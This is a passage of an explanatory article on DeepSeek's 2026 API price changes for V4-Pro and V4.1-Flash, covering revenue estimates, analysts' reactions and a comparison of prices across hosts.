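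The finished V4-Pro was also a better product than the April preview, which made a higher price easier to defend. UDN's *周末優惠？ DeepSeek API平台23日起調整計費規則* reported that it scored 87.9 on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents working at a command line, where Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88.0. It was further behind on broader measures. Caixin Global noted that it trailed Fable 5 and Kimi K3 in most evaluations, and that Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 53, level with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and behind at least eight other models. DeepSeek kept the model name and served only the new version under it, so customers who had been content with the April model could no longer get it from DeepSeek.

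### Investors and revenue

Rai linked the increase to DeepSeek's finances. The company was raising money and had begun preparing to list its shares, so Liang Wenfeng had to weigh investors' expectations for the first time, along with the cost of more computing capacity. Higher revenue would have helped with both. In October DeepSeek raised $15.9 billion at a valuation of $90 billion, up from about $52 billion in June, according to Crunchbase figures that Sacra cites.

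The dates are consistent with investors having influenced the price increase, but no one has produced a statement or document in which DeepSeek gives them as a reason. The chip shortage may have led to both the price increase and the fundraising, since DeepSeek needed money to buy more chips. OhmyNews reports that the largest share of the new money was to go into DeepSeek's own data centers.

Sacra estimates that DeepSeek's annualized revenue was $450 million in July, $500 million in August and $1 billion in September, and concludes that demand held up after the increase. That would support Liang's claim to investors in May that customers would use nearly as many tokens at twice the price.

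The August estimate does not fit this conclusion well. The new rates applied for 15 of August's 31 days, and every rate had risen by at least 50%. If use had not changed, API revenue should have been at least 24% higher than in July, whatever mix of tokens and hours customers used. Sacra's figure rose by only 11%. Customers may have cut back at first, or Sacra may have based its August estimate on the weeks before the increase. September's figure is no better a test of the August prices, because DeepSeek released a better and cheaper model on September 10.

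### How resellers and analysts reacted

Two resellers of the V4 models passed the increase on in different ways. CloudBase adopted DeepSeek's peak and off-peak rates from August 17 and applied them to the remaining term of existing orders, according to its *Notice on DeepSeek-V4 Series Model Price Adjustment*. APIYI charged the peak rate at all hours, so its customers paid four to five times as much for output as before, unless top-up bonuses offset some of the increase.

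Many journalists saw the price increase as the end of an era of cheap Chinese models. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) called it a break from the price war, just after OpenAI had cut its own prices. Engadget wrote that "the cheap ride appears to be at an end." Rai was more measured, noting that DeepSeek was still cheaper than some of its main competitors. V4-Pro's output cost $3.96 per million tokens at peak rates, about 8% of the $50 that Anthropic charged for Fable 5.

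Chinese brokers saw the increase as good for the industry. Kaiyuan Securities argued that companies were moving from using low prices to gain market share to charging what their models were worth, and expected token prices to keep rising. BOC Securities thought V4-Pro's increase was a particularly strong signal, and that rising model prices would help increase demand for Chinese servers and chips.

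These forecasts were outdated within four weeks. DeepSeek was cutting prices again, and analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence concluded that the Chinese price war would not end soon, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美AI价格战加剧 DeepSeek推超低价模型*. They thought Chinese companies still cared more about market share than profit, and that models had become too similar for any one company to keep its prices high.

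A chip shortage explains DeepSeek's price changes at least as well as competition with its rivals, the motive in both readings. DeepSeek raised prices when customers wanted more than it could serve, and cut them when it had a model that needed less hardware.

### Free weekends and a cheaper model

DeepSeek softened the new scheme after less than a week. From August 23, it charged the off-peak rate all day on Saturdays and Sundays, which reduced peak hours from 49 a week to 35. For an agent that runs at a steady pace around the clock, the average price of the day's work fell by about 6%, from 11.0 yuan to 10.3.

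The larger change came on September 10, when V4.1-Flash replaced V4-Flash. DeepSeek (2026) wrote that the new model let it serve more users at a lower cost and that it was passing on the savings. Off-peak prices were 0.02 yuan for a cache hit, 1 yuan for a cache miss and 4 yuan for output, and peak prices were double. Bloomberg Intelligence put the cut at up to 32%, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. That figure matches the fall in the dollar price of uncached input but leaves out cached input, whose price fell by 57%.

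The day's work cost 1.98 yuan on V4.1-Flash off-peak and 3.96 yuan at peak. Both were less than the 4.425 yuan the same work had cost on V4-Pro at the May price. In DeepSeek's own tests, the new model also beat the finished V4-Pro on most programming and agent tasks. It solved 74.2% of the problems in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 62.7% for V4-Pro. For customers who used V4-Pro for such work, the loss of the May price therefore mattered for less than a month.

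V4.1-Flash was weaker than V4-Pro on questions that require a lot of knowledge. It scored 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard academic questions, while V4-Pro scored 42.7, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). An update on October 17 raised V4.1-Flash's score to 42.6 without changing the price.

DeepSeek initially announced that it would retire V4-Pro at noon Beijing time on September 14, sending all requests for it to V4.1-Flash and billing them at the lower Flash rates until a V4.1-Pro was ready. It dropped the plan on September 11. According to Yicai's *DeepSeek：9月14日后将继续提供V4 Pro的API调用服务* (2026), DeepSeek said it would keep V4-Pro available "in response to users", with billing unchanged until further notice.

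Some customers had evidently asked to keep V4-Pro, even though it cost more than four times as much as its proposed replacement. They may have relied on V4-Pro's broader knowledge, or not wanted to switch models in a working product at four days' notice.

Use of DeepSeek's models then grew much faster than in the summer. OhmyNews reported that OpenRouter's customers used 59.2 trillion tokens on V4.1-Flash alone in the second week of November, four times as many as two months earlier. That comparison slightly overstates the growth, because the model launched during the earlier week. But 59.2 trillion is also more than three times the total for all DeepSeek models in early August.

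### Prices at the end of 2026

V4-Pro's official rates in early December 2026 appear to be the same as on August 17, with peak hours on weekdays only. Yotta Labs, which itself sells access to the V4 models, found the rates unchanged in its October 19 update. DeepSeek had not given a date for a V4.1-Pro by then.

Customers who want the April version have to use another provider or run it themselves, which is possible because its weights remain public. The table compares some V4-Pro rates in dollars per million tokens. The prices for Baidu, StreamLake and Relace come from *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 API Pricing & Speed* and date from October 11.

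| Seller | Version | Cached input | New input | Output | Day's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, May price (ended) | April | 0.003625 | 0.435 | 0.87 | $0.64 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | August | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 | $1.25 |
| DeepSeek, peak | August | 0.044 | 1.32 | 3.96 | $2.51 |
| Baidu | April | 0.014 | 0.171 | 0.341 | $0.37 |
| StreamLake | April | 0.017 | 0.209 | 0.418 | $0.45 |
| Relace | April | 0.13 | 0.169 | 4.20 | $2.18 |
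| Yotta Labs | Not stated | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.97 | $10.49 |

The advertised input price was a poor guide to which host was cheapest. Relace had the lowest rate for new input of the 19 hosts compared, but the day's work cost six times as much there as at Baidu. Yotta Labs advertises the same rates at all hours, a quarter below DeepSeek's peak rates for new input and output. But it has no discount for cached input, so the day's work costs more than four times as much there as at DeepSeek's peak rates.

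The low October prices did not last everywhere. On December 4 the April version cost $0.89 for input, about twice the May price, and $1.51 for output on OpenRouter, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). The day before, input cost $0.59. The site counted 47 price changes in 91 days, with input ranging from $0.21 in early October to $1.60 in mid-September. It attributes the changes to DeepSeek, but they more likely reflect the prices of other hosts, because DeepSeek's own API had stopped serving the April version in August.

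At the December 4 prices, one million new input tokens and 200,000 output tokens cost $1.19 on the April version. DeepSeek charged $1.06 off-peak for the same tokens on the improved August version.

Hosts can also stop offering an old model. Doubleword says it retired the April version on October 30 and now directs customers to the August one.
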